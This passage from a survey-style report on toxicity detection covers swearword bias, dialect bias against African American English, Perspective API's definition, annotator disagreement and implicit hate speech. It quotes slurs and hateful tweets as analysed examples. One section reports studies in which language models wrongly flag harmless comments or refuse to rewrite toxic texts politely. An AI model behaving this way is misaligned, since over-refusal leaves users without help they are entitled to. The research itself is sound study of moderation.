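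**Profanity and hate speech.** In *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech*, Malmasi and Zampieri (2018) tested whether classifiers of the time could tell profanity from hate speech. They used 14,509 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' project, sorted into hate speech (2,399), offensive language without hate speech (4,836) and neither (7,274). Their best system combined 16 simple classifiers, each using a different kind of word or letter pattern, and labelled 80% of the tweets correctly.

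That figure combines very different results for the categories. The system found 96% of the inoffensive tweets but only 36% of the hateful ones, which it often labelled as merely offensive. Coarse words were strong evidence for both hateful and offensive tweets, so they did little to distinguish the two. The system also labelled "Girls like you need to be 6 feet under" as inoffensive, presumably because it has no coarse word. Malmasi and Zampieri add that in many of the apparent errors they checked, the system was right and the human label was wrong.

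Classifiers improve somewhat when they are given information about how a swearword is used. Holgate and colleagues trained a model to predict the six functions and added its predictions to Davidson and colleagues' hate speech classifier. The classifier's F1 score for hate speech rose from 0.34 to 0.40. In *Investigating the role of swear words in abusive language detection tasks*, Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2022) likewise detected abuse better on several standard datasets by adding a prediction of whether each swearword was abusive. An example from their study shows why this could help. On a forum for programmers, one user told another to "mind your own f*cking business", and a second used the same word to call someone a genius and thank them.

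### Swearwords and recent language models

Those studies used classifiers that are now very old, and large language models make much more use of context. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how much offensive words still mislead these models. They collected comments that people had judged harmless and divided them by whether they contained an offensive term, which could be a slur or an insult as well as profanity. All eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with such terms than of those without. Within each group of models, the larger ones tended to make fewer mistakes.

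About half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged as toxic contained no offensive term. Because such comments outnumbered the others by more than three to one in each dataset, this even split implies that the error rate was several times higher when an offensive term was present. A filter that corrected only for offensive words would still leave about half of the mistakes. Some of these seem to be related to topic, as adding a topical cue before a comment changed how often the models wrongly flagged it.

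*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which any of nine models wrongly refused to rewrite a toxic text politely. Swearwords appeared in about 50% of the refused texts from one dataset, 60% from another and 20% from a third. The researchers conclude that swearwords matter less than the meaning of the text. This is plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence on their own. To tell whether swearwords make refusal more likely, we would also need to know how common they are in the texts that the models did rewrite.

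Recent models still rely on swearwords, but they seem to do so less than Detoxify does. None of the models that Wang and colleagues tested is close to the best available in late 2026, so the effect may be smaller now. Newer models also make mistakes unrelated to profanity. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, tends to flag comments that contain the word "you".

### Profanity and dialect

A word that is taboo in one community may be ordinary in another. African American English (AAE) is a family of English dialects spoken mainly by Black Americans, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

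Sap and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in two large sets of labelled tweets. To estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, they used a model that other researchers had built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in Davidson and colleagues' data, and of 0.36 with the label "abusive" in Founta and colleagues' dataset of about 100,000 tweets.

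Classifiers trained on these tweets learned the association. The one trained on Davidson and colleagues' data flagged 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of the inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, both classifiers rated AAE tweets as offensive or abusive about twice as often as white-aligned ones. The first classifier was also tested on tweets by users who had reported their race, and it rated tweets by African Americans as offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white users.

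These comparisons assume that average toxicity is the same across dialects, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. A strict supporter of the profanity definition could object that the extra flags are not errors. If AAE speakers use more of the words in *L*, their tweets are toxic more often by that definition. The objection is consistent, but it has a serious drawback, because it means that a platform that deletes profanity will delete more of what Black users write even when they are no more hostile than anyone else.

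Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would label 1,351 tweets differently if they knew more about the writer. One group of crowd workers saw only the tweets, another was told each tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

| What annotators saw | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
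| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced annotators' belief that a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly reduced their own offence. The information alone may not explain the effect, because the instructions for both informed groups also said that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave the "-ass" suffix as an example. Some workers may have been following this advice. Sap and colleagues mention another possibility, that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may answer more leniently when someone draws their attention to race.

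Harris and colleagues examined whether the words or the grammar of AAE cause classifiers to flag it. They trained two classifiers on much the same data as Sap and colleagues and applied them to 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE. In about 6,000 tweets with swearwords, they then replaced the swearwords with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". The share that the first classifier labeled offensive fell from 96% to 64%, and the share that the second labeled hateful fell from 28% to 5%.

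Grammar made little difference. The first classifier called 28% of all the AAE tweets offensive, and about the same share of those with typical AAE verb forms, such as "finna" or the habitual "be". Vocabulary therefore seems to explain much more of the problem than grammar. It may not explain everything, since 64% is still more than twice the overall rate. But the replacement removed all the swearwords and kept the meaning in only 78% of the 50 tweets checked. Sap and colleagues had found that removing any single word from the data left almost all the correlations with AAE in place, so deleting one or two entries from a list would probably not solve the problem.

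### Attempts to remove the association

Zhou and colleagues tried to stop classifiers from relying on swearwords and dialect. They used 86,000 tweets from Founta and colleagues' dataset, in which the presence of a swearword correlated with the toxic label at 0.67. An ordinary classifier trained on these tweets was 94% accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged 65% of the non-toxic tweets that contained a swearword.

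One method trained two models together. The first model's only input was how often certain trigger words appeared, while the second model's input was the whole tweet. Because the first model already accounted for whatever the trigger words could predict, training pushed the second to learn from other features. The researchers then kept only the second model. When the trigger words were swearwords, this greatly reduced false alarms on tweets with swearwords, but overall accuracy fell to 90%, and false alarms on tweets with neutral identity words rose from about 10% to 14%.

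The other approach was to train on only a third of the tweets, leaving out those that seemed too easy to classify and were therefore likely to reflect superficial patterns. This lowered the correlation between swearwords and toxic labels only to 0.58 at best. Classifiers trained on the most difficult or ambiguous tweets kept their accuracy and made fewer mistakes with identity words, but improved little on swearwords. With every method, the classifiers still flagged Black authors' tweets disproportionately.

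The labels were probably the main obstacle. Judging by the classifier's results, annotators had labelled more than nine in ten of the test tweets with swearwords as toxic. A model that learns to ignore swearwords will disagree with those labels more often, so its measured accuracy will fall even if its judgements are better by another definition. Zhou and colleagues point out that these methods were invented for tasks where the misleading patterns were mostly accidents of how people had written the examples, whereas the patterns in toxicity data reflect social attitudes to certain words and dialects.

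Zhou and colleagues had more success changing the labels. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate AAE tweets labeled toxic into white-aligned English. If the classifier classified the translation as non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. A classifier trained on the corrected labels showed less bias against AAE and Black authors. They present this method only as a proof of concept. The translation may remove the word that caused the flag even when the writer used it as an insult, so some toxic tweets could be labeled non-toxic.

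### The seven sentences judged by profanity

The table shows how the pure rule labels the seven test sentences when *L* contains swearwords and slurs. The rule is always correct under its own definition of toxicity, so the last column compares its labels with those from a definition that counts hostile intent or prejudice as toxic.

| Sentence | Word in *L* | Verdict | Error by the other definition |
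|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mosquito bites | Swearword | Toxic | Over-flagged |
| B. Black doctors | None | Not toxic | Under-flagged |
| C. Threat over the dishes | None | Not toxic | None, if it is a joke |
| D. "I am a gay man" | None | Not toxic | None |
| E. Reclaimed slur | Slur | Toxic | Over-flagged |
| F. "You are a worthless idiot" | None | Not toxic | Under-flagged |
| G. F quoted to condemn it | None | Not toxic | None |

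The rule flags only two sentences, a complaint about insects and a friendly greeting, and does not flag an insult or a prejudiced remark. The swearword in A only emphasizes the pain, and the slur in E signals solidarity. B contains no objectionable words, but what it implies about Black doctors is prejudiced. Because the sentences were chosen to show how the definitions differ, these results don't show how often the rule is wrong in practice.

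The rule classifies C, D and G correctly, but for the wrong reasons. It would also pass C if the threat were serious. D passes because *L* leaves out identity words, but a list that included "gay" would flag it. G passes only because the insult it quotes has no swearword, and the rule would flag a post that quoted a swearword to condemn it.

Adding "idiot" to the list would catch F, but it would also flag G and comments from people who call themselves idiots for losing their keys. A classifier such as Detoxify would probably flag the same comments without a word list, since the word "stupid" in a sentence about an essay sharply raised its score.

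## Toxicity defined by the effect on readers

Under a reader-effect definition, a text is toxic if it would offend readers or drive them away, regardless of what its author meant or which words it contains. The best-known version is Perspective API's, which became the default in NLP research. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

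The definition combines a judgement about manners with a prediction about readers' behaviour. The word "someone" makes the prediction very easy to satisfy, since almost any comment on a busy site will drive somebody away. Jigsaw's instructions to annotators used "people" instead, which suggests a more general reaction but doesn't specify which people or how many.

According to Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), the idea that toxic comments make people leave a discussion came from a meeting between Jigsaw's team and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The team concluded that abuse stops people from expressing themselves or makes them give up on conversations. It also cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. The survey supports the concern that harassment silences people,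 which is slightly different from making them leave, since they may have kept reading.

Defining toxicity by its effect on readers makes sense for a website that wants its users to keep talking. Moderators don't have to guess the writer's intent, and a politely worded insult can count as toxic even if it contains no words on a banned list. Standards can also vary between communities, because a remark that would drive people away from a gardening forum might not bother boxing fans.

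### How Perspective API works

A developer sends the Perspective API a short text and names the attributes to score, and the API returns a score between 0 and 1 for each one (Google, *Get started with Perspective API*). *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Google and Jigsaw, includes the definitions that its annotators received for five of the attributes.

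| Attribute | Definition given to annotators |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion |
| Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative towards a person or group |
| Profanity | Swearwords, curse words or other obscene language |
| Identity attack | Negative or hateful towards someone because of their identity |
| Threat | Describes an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence |

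Only the first of these mentions the reader's reaction. The profanity attribute is close to a pure profanity definition, and the threat attribute mentions intention, so Perspective offers several definitions of harmful language. Hartmann and colleagues criticize Jigsaw for never explaining how the attributes relate to overall toxicity or whether the list is complete. Most later research kept only the toxicity score.

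For each training comment, Jigsaw calculates the fraction of annotators who marked it as toxic, then trains a model to predict that fraction from the text. *A New Generation of Perspective API* describes a later version in which a single model covers many languages and takes individual characters as input instead of whole words.

The service receives no information about who is speaking, whom they are addressing or what came before. It also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues could not find in the published documentation. An insult after that point therefore has no effect on the score.

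The user of the service chooses the threshold. Coral, a comment system for news sites, had a default of 0.8 that each newsroom could change. The choice of attribute also affects what gets flagged. According to the documentation for a plugin for Discourse, a forum program, the plugin flags "I f*****g love you man" if it uses the ordinary toxicity score but not if it uses the severe toxicity score.

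Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against using the early service for automated moderation because its models made too many errors. It suggested that the scores could help moderators choose what to review or authors reconsider what they were writing. But Jigsaw could not control what its clients did, and Rieder and Skop note that some tools can publish comments that score below a threshold without human review.

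### Rude, off-putting or both

The labelling scheme that Hartmann and colleagues examined counts a comment as toxic if it is either rude or likely to make people leave, while the published definition requires both. Suppose that ten comments in a hundred are rude, eight are likely to make people leave, and five are both. The definition then covers five comments and the labelling scheme covers thirteen. Someone who relies on the published wording would expect a much narrower category than the model has learned.

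Some of the extra comments are rude but bother nobody, such as banter between friends. Others put readers off without being rude. A polite account of surgery might put off readers of a cookery forum, and a man's mention of his husband might put off readers who are hostile to gay people. Under a definition that requires rudeness, readers' prejudice alone can't make the man's comment toxic, but under the labelling scheme it can.

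The mismatch may not affect all of Jigsaw's data. Goyal and colleagues report that their annotators received the published definition, including both conditions. Even so, an annotator who finds a comment very rude may not consider whether it would make anyone leave the discussion.

### Whether toxic comments make people leave

Hartmann and colleagues also dispute the premise that toxic comments drive people away, citing three studies. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and the amount they read. Rathje and colleagues (2021) found that hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of how often people shared a post on Facebook and Twitter. Saveski and colleagues (2021) found that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to attract more replies than others.

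The experiment is the best evidence of the three, because large or heated discussions may attract toxic comments rather than result from them. It shows that toxic content can raise average engagement. This can happen even if some people leave, as long as those who stay spend enough extra time reading and arguing. Time spent on a platform is also a poor measure of whether anyone left a particular discussion, since a user can leave one thread for another.

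The evidence therefore shows that the definition is incomplete, but does not refute it. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same comment can repel some readers and engage others, so the effect depends on the reader as well as the text. A single score for the text cannot capture this difference. Testing the definition with engagement figures is also risky, because a comment that drives out its targets and entertains everybody else would look like a success.

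### What a score of 0.8 means

Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. Toxic comments are much rarer on most sites, so reading a score as a probability would overstate the chance that a comment there is toxic.

Suppose that a score of 0.8 is the correct probability of toxicity for comments in the balanced dataset. Comments with this score then include four toxic ones for every non-toxic one. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, non-toxic comments are 99 times as common as toxic ones, instead of equally common, so there are 99 non-toxic comments with a score of 0.8 for every four toxic ones. The probability that such a comment is toxic is 4/103, or about 3.9%.

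In general, if *s* is the score and *b* is the share of toxic comments on the site, the probability is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)). The table shows the result for three scores. The middle row uses the share of comments in Yue and Vance's news data that their crowd raters judged toxic.

| Share of comments that are toxic | Score 0.7 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 95% |
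| 7.6% | 16% | 25% | 61% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 3.9% | 16% |

On the site with 1% toxic comments, a comment would need a score of 0.99 to be as likely toxic as not. These figures assume that the site's toxic and non-toxic comments each resemble those in the balanced dataset. They also apply only to comments with exactly the given score. If the site flags everything above 0.8, more than 3.9% of the flagged comments will be toxic, because some have much higher scores.

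The normalisation keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not affect a moderator who starts with the highest-scoring comments. It matters to a researcher who reports that comments above 0.8 are "80% likely to be toxic", or who picks a threshold without checking a sample by hand.

### Using the score to measure something else

Many researchers have used the toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility, which overlap with toxicity but are not the same. Some used the identity attack score as a proxy for hate speech and acknowledged that the two differ. Hartmann and colleagues object more strongly to studies that used the general toxicity score without mentioning that toxicity differs from what they were studying.

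Gervais and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, measured the cost. They compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of whether each tweet was uncivil. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A system with a precision and recall of 0.33 each would have this F1 score, and so would one that found 94% of the uncivil tweets but was right about only 20% of those it flagged. Flagging every tweet would also give an F1 of 0.33 if a fifth were uncivil. Choosing a better threshold could not help, because the researchers had already tried them all. Politicians can be uncivil in measured language that would not make a typical commenter leave, so the result doesn't show that Perspective is bad at detecting toxicity as Jigsaw defines it.

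Even when researchers use the score for its intended purpose, it may not reflect readers' reactions equally well in every language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which the same insult scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Hindi speakers are unlikely to mind the insult so much less than English speakers do.

### Whose reaction counts

A definition based on readers' reactions needs a way to choose the readers. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues ran two experiments to test how much this choice matters. The first had 641 participants, of whom 85% were white and 13% Black, and 59% liberal and 29% conservative. Of the 15 posts they rated, five were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearwords.

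Participants rated how offensive each post seemed to them and how offensive it could seem to anyone, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Participants also rated how racist each post was and answered questionnaires about their beliefs. The table shows how these beliefs correlated with the offensiveness ratings.

| Participants' beliefs | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearwords |
|---|---|---|
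| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | Not significant |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | Not significant |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| There is a correct way to use English | −0.15 | 0.11 |

Conservatives and traditionalists found the anti-Black posts less offensive than other people did, and the swearing more offensive. Replacing one group of annotators with another would therefore change which kinds of text count as toxic, as well as how many, and adjusting the threshold could not undo the change.

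Women found the anti-Black posts more offensive than men did, by 0.32 standard deviations, and Black participants found them more offensive than white participants did, by 0.30. The gap between Black and white participants was small in absolute terms, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. People with different beliefs disagreed about how offensive these posts were, but the overall ranking of the three kinds of post was clear, with the anti-Black posts rated far more offensive than the other two.

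None of the participants' beliefs or identities was significantly associated with how offensive they found the AAE posts. People with racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09), but those beliefs explain less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers had expected white participants to find AAE more offensive than Black participants did, but found no such difference.

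The second experiment was closer to how researchers usually build a dataset. In it, 173 participants rated 571 posts, and each post had six raters: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. A vulgar post could now also be anti-Black or in AAE. Participants with racist beliefs again rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a model coefficient of −0.13, which looks standardised but is not directly comparable). This time conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21). The coefficient for racism rose to 0.47 when AAE posts contained a reclaimed anti-Black slur. The researchers did not draw separate conclusions about vulgar posts from this experiment, because many of them were also anti-Black or in AAE.

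Both experiments produced the same finding about anti-Black posts, so it is fairly solid. The finding about AAE is weaker because it appeared clearly only when the posts could also contain swearwords and slurs. Some conservatives may have been reacting to those words rather than to the dialect.

Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for the 571 posts with different groups' ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. For AAE posts, the scores were closer to women's racism ratings than to men's (a difference of 0.22), and closer to those of people who believed in correct English (0.14) or traditional values (0.10). They were also slightly closer to white participants' ratings than to Black participants' (0.08).

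The differences for racist beliefs and for race narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers used offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts instead of racism ratings, no group's ratings were significantly closer to Perspective's scores. This matters because Perspective's toxicity score is supposed to measure something like offensiveness. Of the researchers' 80 such comparisons, 13 were significant, while chance alone would produce about four. So Perspective's scores probably did match some groups' ratings more closely than others' in 2021, but the evidence that they more closely matched the ratings of people with racist beliefs is thin. Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot study.

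Goyal and colleagues tested whether annotators from a minority rate comments differently from other annotators when many of the comments mention that minority. They recruited a group of African Americans, a group of LGBTQ people and a control group of people who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments, about two-thirds of which mentioned one of the two minorities.

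Overall, the groups differed little. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ group and did not differ significantly from those of the African American group. But the groups disagreed more on individual comments, in both directions. On a four-point scale, each minority group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point for over 12% of the comments. With only five raters per group, some of these gaps must be due to chance.

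In one of the most extreme disagreements, all five control raters called a sarcastic comment toxic for suggesting that a man was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. None of the African American raters did, apparently because they read it as a criticism of racism. Another comment pointedly remarked on the race of a killer and his victims, and all of the African American raters but none of the control raters called it toxic. Perspective scored the first comment 0.56 and the second 0.38, so any threshold that caught the second would also have caught the first.

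One response is to predict each reader's reaction instead of the average reader's. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning a classifier such as Perspective to individual people improved its accuracy by 86% on average. This suits a filter that hides comments from one person at their request, but it is less useful to a moderator who has to decide whether a comment stays up for everyone.

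### Asking for an opinion or asking for a rule to be applied

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask people for their own view and treat disagreement as information. In prescriptive annotation, they give people a rule and ask them to apply it, even if they disagree with it.

Descriptive labels are useful for studying how opinions differ, or for predicting how acceptable a moderation decision would be to different users. But to represent a population, researchers may need dozens or hundreds of annotators for each text. Sap and colleagues had 641, but for only 15 posts, and many datasets have between three and five. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025), however, collected new labels for 1,983 comments from one of Jigsaw's datasets and found that five annotations per comment were enough to capture meaningful patterns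 of disagreement. Researchers also cannot easily tell an unusual opinion from a careless answer.

Prescriptive labels are better for training a model to enforce one policy consistently. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, and the researchers can correct it. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it. But detailed rules take a lot of work to write (the guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021), and no set of guidelines covers every case.

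Detailed rules sharply raised agreement between annotators in Röttger and colleagues' experiment with 200 Twitter posts. Low agreement without such rules is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen posts on which earlier annotators disagreed. People who received only a short definition probably fell back on their own views, since they disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their personal opinion. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, Hou (2024) also obtained higher agreement between people and language models with rules than earlier researchers had with descriptive instructions.

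Agreement between annotators does not prove that a definition of toxicity is good. Two annotators who use the same list of swearwords will agree almost perfectly, but both will miss an insult that contains none of them. Agreement is also a problem when toxicity is defined by whether a comment would make readers leave a discussion, because that depends on how readers react. Guidelines that make annotators agree may do so by replacing their reactions with the guideline writer's.

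Jigsaw's definition falls awkwardly between the two approaches because it asks annotators to predict how "people" would react, rather than to give their own opinion or check the text against a rule. The definition is so short that most annotators presumably imagine people like themselves. Jigsaw then trains its models on the combined votes, so the result looks like a single standard, although nobody wrote it down.

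Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to choose one of the two approaches and say which. They think Davidson and colleagues' hate speech dataset, for example, does not clearly follow either. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds that annotators of rule-based datasets rarely record which rule they applied to which text. If they did, later users who rejected a rule could identify the labels that depended on it.

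### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate service of this kind.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to study how it behaved, but not to score new texts or check old results by rerunning them.

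The definition will outlast the service because Detoxify, the most widely used open-source alternative, inherited it from the data of three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. Newer moderation models such as ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of their instructions, so their users must supply a definition, which can be any they like. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people keep no better records of changes to such instructions than Jigsaw kept of changes to its models.

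### The seven sentences judged by two readers

A reader-effect definition can't be applied until someone specifies the reader, so the table uses two invented people. Ruth holds traditional values, dislikes coarse language and thinks that people exaggerate racism. Sam is Black and gay, swears freely with his friends and belongs to the group that uses the slur in sentence E. Neither is meant to be typical. Following the published definition, a sentence counts as toxic for a reader who both finds it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably leave because of it.

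| Sentence | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mosquito bites | Toxic | Not toxic |
| B. Black doctors | Not toxic | Toxic |
| C. Threat over the dishes | Toxic | Not toxic |
| D. "I am a gay man" | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| E. Reclaimed slur | Toxic | Not toxic |
| F. "You are a worthless idiot" | Toxic | Toxic |
| G. F quoted to condemn it | Not toxic | Not toxic |

Ruth and Sam agree only about D, F and G. Ruth objects to the swearword in A, the violent language in C and the slur in E, while Sam recognises A as a complaint, C as a joke and E as a greeting. Sam leaves because of B, which Ruth accepts as a preference.

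No single score can suit both Ruth and Sam, because Ruth needs A to score above the threshold and B below it, and Sam needs the opposite. If the site lowers the threshold until it catches both sentences, each of them loses a comment they find harmless.

They agree about D only because the definition requires both conditions. Ruth may be uncomfortable enough with the subject to leave, but she does not think the sentence is rude. Under the labelling scheme that accepts either condition, her discomfort alone would make it toxic. An early version of Perspective did score this sentence as toxic, although the more likely cause was how often the word "gay" appeared in toxic training comments.

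## Implicit toxicity: prejudice without offensive words

A text is implicitly toxic if its words are inoffensive but it invites readers to infer a demeaning claim about a person or group. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, quote a joke that there are no Mexicans in Star Trek because they "don't work in the future either". None of these words is offensive, but "either" makes sense only if Mexicans don't work now, so anyone who gets the joke has to supply the stereotype that they are lazy.

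Many researchers use a looser test and call abuse implicit whenever it contains no unambiguously abusive word. By that test, "Men should drive and women should cook" is implicit, although it states its claim outright. This test is easier to automate because a computer can check a text against a list of words, but the result depends on the list. Wiegand and colleagues read 2,500 abusive posts that contained no word from their lexicon of abusive words. They judged 14.5% of the posts explicitly abusive, as these contained abusive words missing from the lexicon.

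Judging comments by their offensive words can even single out the wrong one as hateful. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), a study of implicit hate speech in English and Chinese, includes a comment that uses profanity to praise a gamer's skill, and another that politely calls a "cotton picker" proficient. Only the polite comment is hateful, and a reader who knows nothing about American slavery would probably not recognize it as such.

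### Explicit or implicit, directed or general

The table gives an example of each kind of abuse in the typology of Waseem and colleagues. They compare the distinction between explicit and implicit abuse to the one between a word's literal meaning and its social associations.

| Target | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| A particular person | "Go kill yourself" | "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" |
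| A group in general | A call to kill all the members of a group, using a slur for them | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

Both implicit examples depend on context. The remark to Brendan could be a sincere compliment, and the sentence about lawns is prejudiced only because "them" refers to an ethnic group.

Waseem and colleagues expected annotators to find abuse easier to recognise when it has an identifiable victim. As evidence they cite a cyberbullying study in which annotators agreed 93% of the time, and studies of hate speech and offensive language with kappas of about 0.60 to 0.80. The figures are not directly comparable because only kappa corrects for chance agreement. The researchers' advice is still sensible. They recommend expert annotators for implicit abuse, and detection systems that use information about the people involved as well as the text.

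### The main forms

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) divides implicit hate speech into six categories. The last column of the table shows how common each was among 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets from American hate groups' accounts.

| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White grievance | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | 35% |
| Incitement to violence | Phrases such as "white brotherhood" | 28% |
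| Stereotypes and misinformation | "Can someone tell the black people in Chicago to stop killing one another" | 25% |
| Inferiority | "the best places to live are majority white" | 6% |
| Irony | "Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | 3% |
| Threats and intimidation | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 1% |

Some of these labels are broader than they sound. Incitement includes praise for Nazism and displays of a group's unity, even without a call for violence. Threats include proposals to take away people's rights.

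Some **stereotypes** sound like praise, such as "Jews are good at making money", and a system that looks only for negative statements would miss them. Wiegand and colleagues point out that the same words about women would not be abusive, because no such stereotype about women exists. They put claims that a group commits crimes in a separate category, since "Muslims are looting old people's homes" would be abusive whichever group it named.

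In **irony**, the writer says one thing and means another. "It's always fun watching sports with a woman in the room" is insulting if the writer means the opposite. The Disney tweet is harder to interpret. ElSherief and colleagues read it as a complaint that the company hires only foreigners, or really only non-white people. They could read it this way because they knew which hate group had posted it.

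**Comparisons** often target individuals and may have nothing to do with prejudice, as in "You sing like a dying bird". Comparisons that target a group can imply that its members are less than human, even without naming an animal, as when a post says that Muslim women in headscarves "waddle" around the streets.

**Coded terms** have an ordinary meaning for most readers and a hostile one for some. Users of some forums wrote "skypes" for Jews and "Googles" for Black people, and antisemites put triple brackets around a name or pronoun to mark someone as Jewish. Coded language is not always prejudiced, though. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) examines it in Chinese online reviews, where customers use it for everyday complaints, such as bad food.

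**Feigned concern** has no category of its own in either scheme. The tweet about Chicago reads as a plea to save lives, but it presents killing as something Black people in general do. White grievance often works similarly, since the writer appears to be objecting to racism.

Wiegand and colleagues also counted how often each form occurred in their 2,500 posts from five datasets. On average, 15% of the posts presented a group as criminals or wrongdoers, 12% expressed other stereotypes and 9% were jokes. Comparisons and sarcasm made up 0.4% each. The researchers could not classify 24%, including posts such as "Ouch!" that made no sense without a missing link or picture. These figures partly reflect how people assembled the datasets, as nearly all the jokes came from one of them, Social Bias Frames.

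### Building a dataset of implicit hate

ElSherief and colleagues started with a list of hate groups from the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation. They sorted the groups into eight ideologies, such as neo-Nazi, anti-Muslim and Black separatist, and chose the three Twitter accounts with the most followers in each. This gave them 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017. They kept tweets that contained one of the 25 most characteristic words of each ideology. They then discarded tweets that Davidson and colleagues' classifier labelled offensive, and tweets with a word from two lists of swearwords and hate terms.

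Three crowd workers labelled each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful. All three agreed on 46% of the tweets, and at least two agreed on 95%. Of the roughly 19,100 tweets with a majority label, about 26% were implicitly hateful, 5% explicitly hateful and 69% not hateful. Because the non-hateful tweets came from the same accounts as the hateful ones, a classifier could not succeed just by recognising how hate groups write. But the dataset provides little evidence of how a classifier would treat ordinary people who discuss the same subjects.

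The crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time when sorting the implicit tweets into the six categories, so the researchers trained three research assistants over seven practice rounds. The assistants' kappa was then 0.61 on one test and 0.55 on a later one. They also decided that 15% of the tweets the crowd had called implicitly hateful were not hateful. To get more examples of the rarer categories, the researchers added tweets that a classifier had picked out and posts from two other datasets, for a total of 6,346.

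Two annotators then named the target of each tweet and wrote what it implied, using a pattern such as "immigrants are..." or "immigrants do...". For a tweet saying that Black people "only seem to thrive in white countries", an annotator gave the implied meaning as Black people can't survive without white people. These implied statements are the most useful part of the dataset, because anyone who disputes a label can see which claim the annotator inferred.

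ElSherief and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write such statements. Its statement for the same tweet was that Black people are inferior. Its best statements overlapped substantially with the annotators' wording, although some overlap was inevitable because both sets followed the same short pattern.

The detectors of the time did poorly on implicit hate. Perspective had an F1 score of 0.55, and the best classifier the researchers trained on their own data reached 0.70. They examined 100 hateful tweets that this classifier missed. About a quarter depended on how the writer presented a group, and 19% on the relation between two harmless statements, as in "I like him and he's white". Coded symbols and irony each appeared in 15%.

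The classifier missed 36% of the tweets in the incitement category and 30% of those expressing white grievance, but only 9% of the ironic ones and 6% of the threats. Irony is probably harder to detect than the 9% suggests. Most of the ironic and threatening examples were added later, and the researchers warn that examples picked out by one classifier may be easier for other classifiers too.

### Generating ToxiGen

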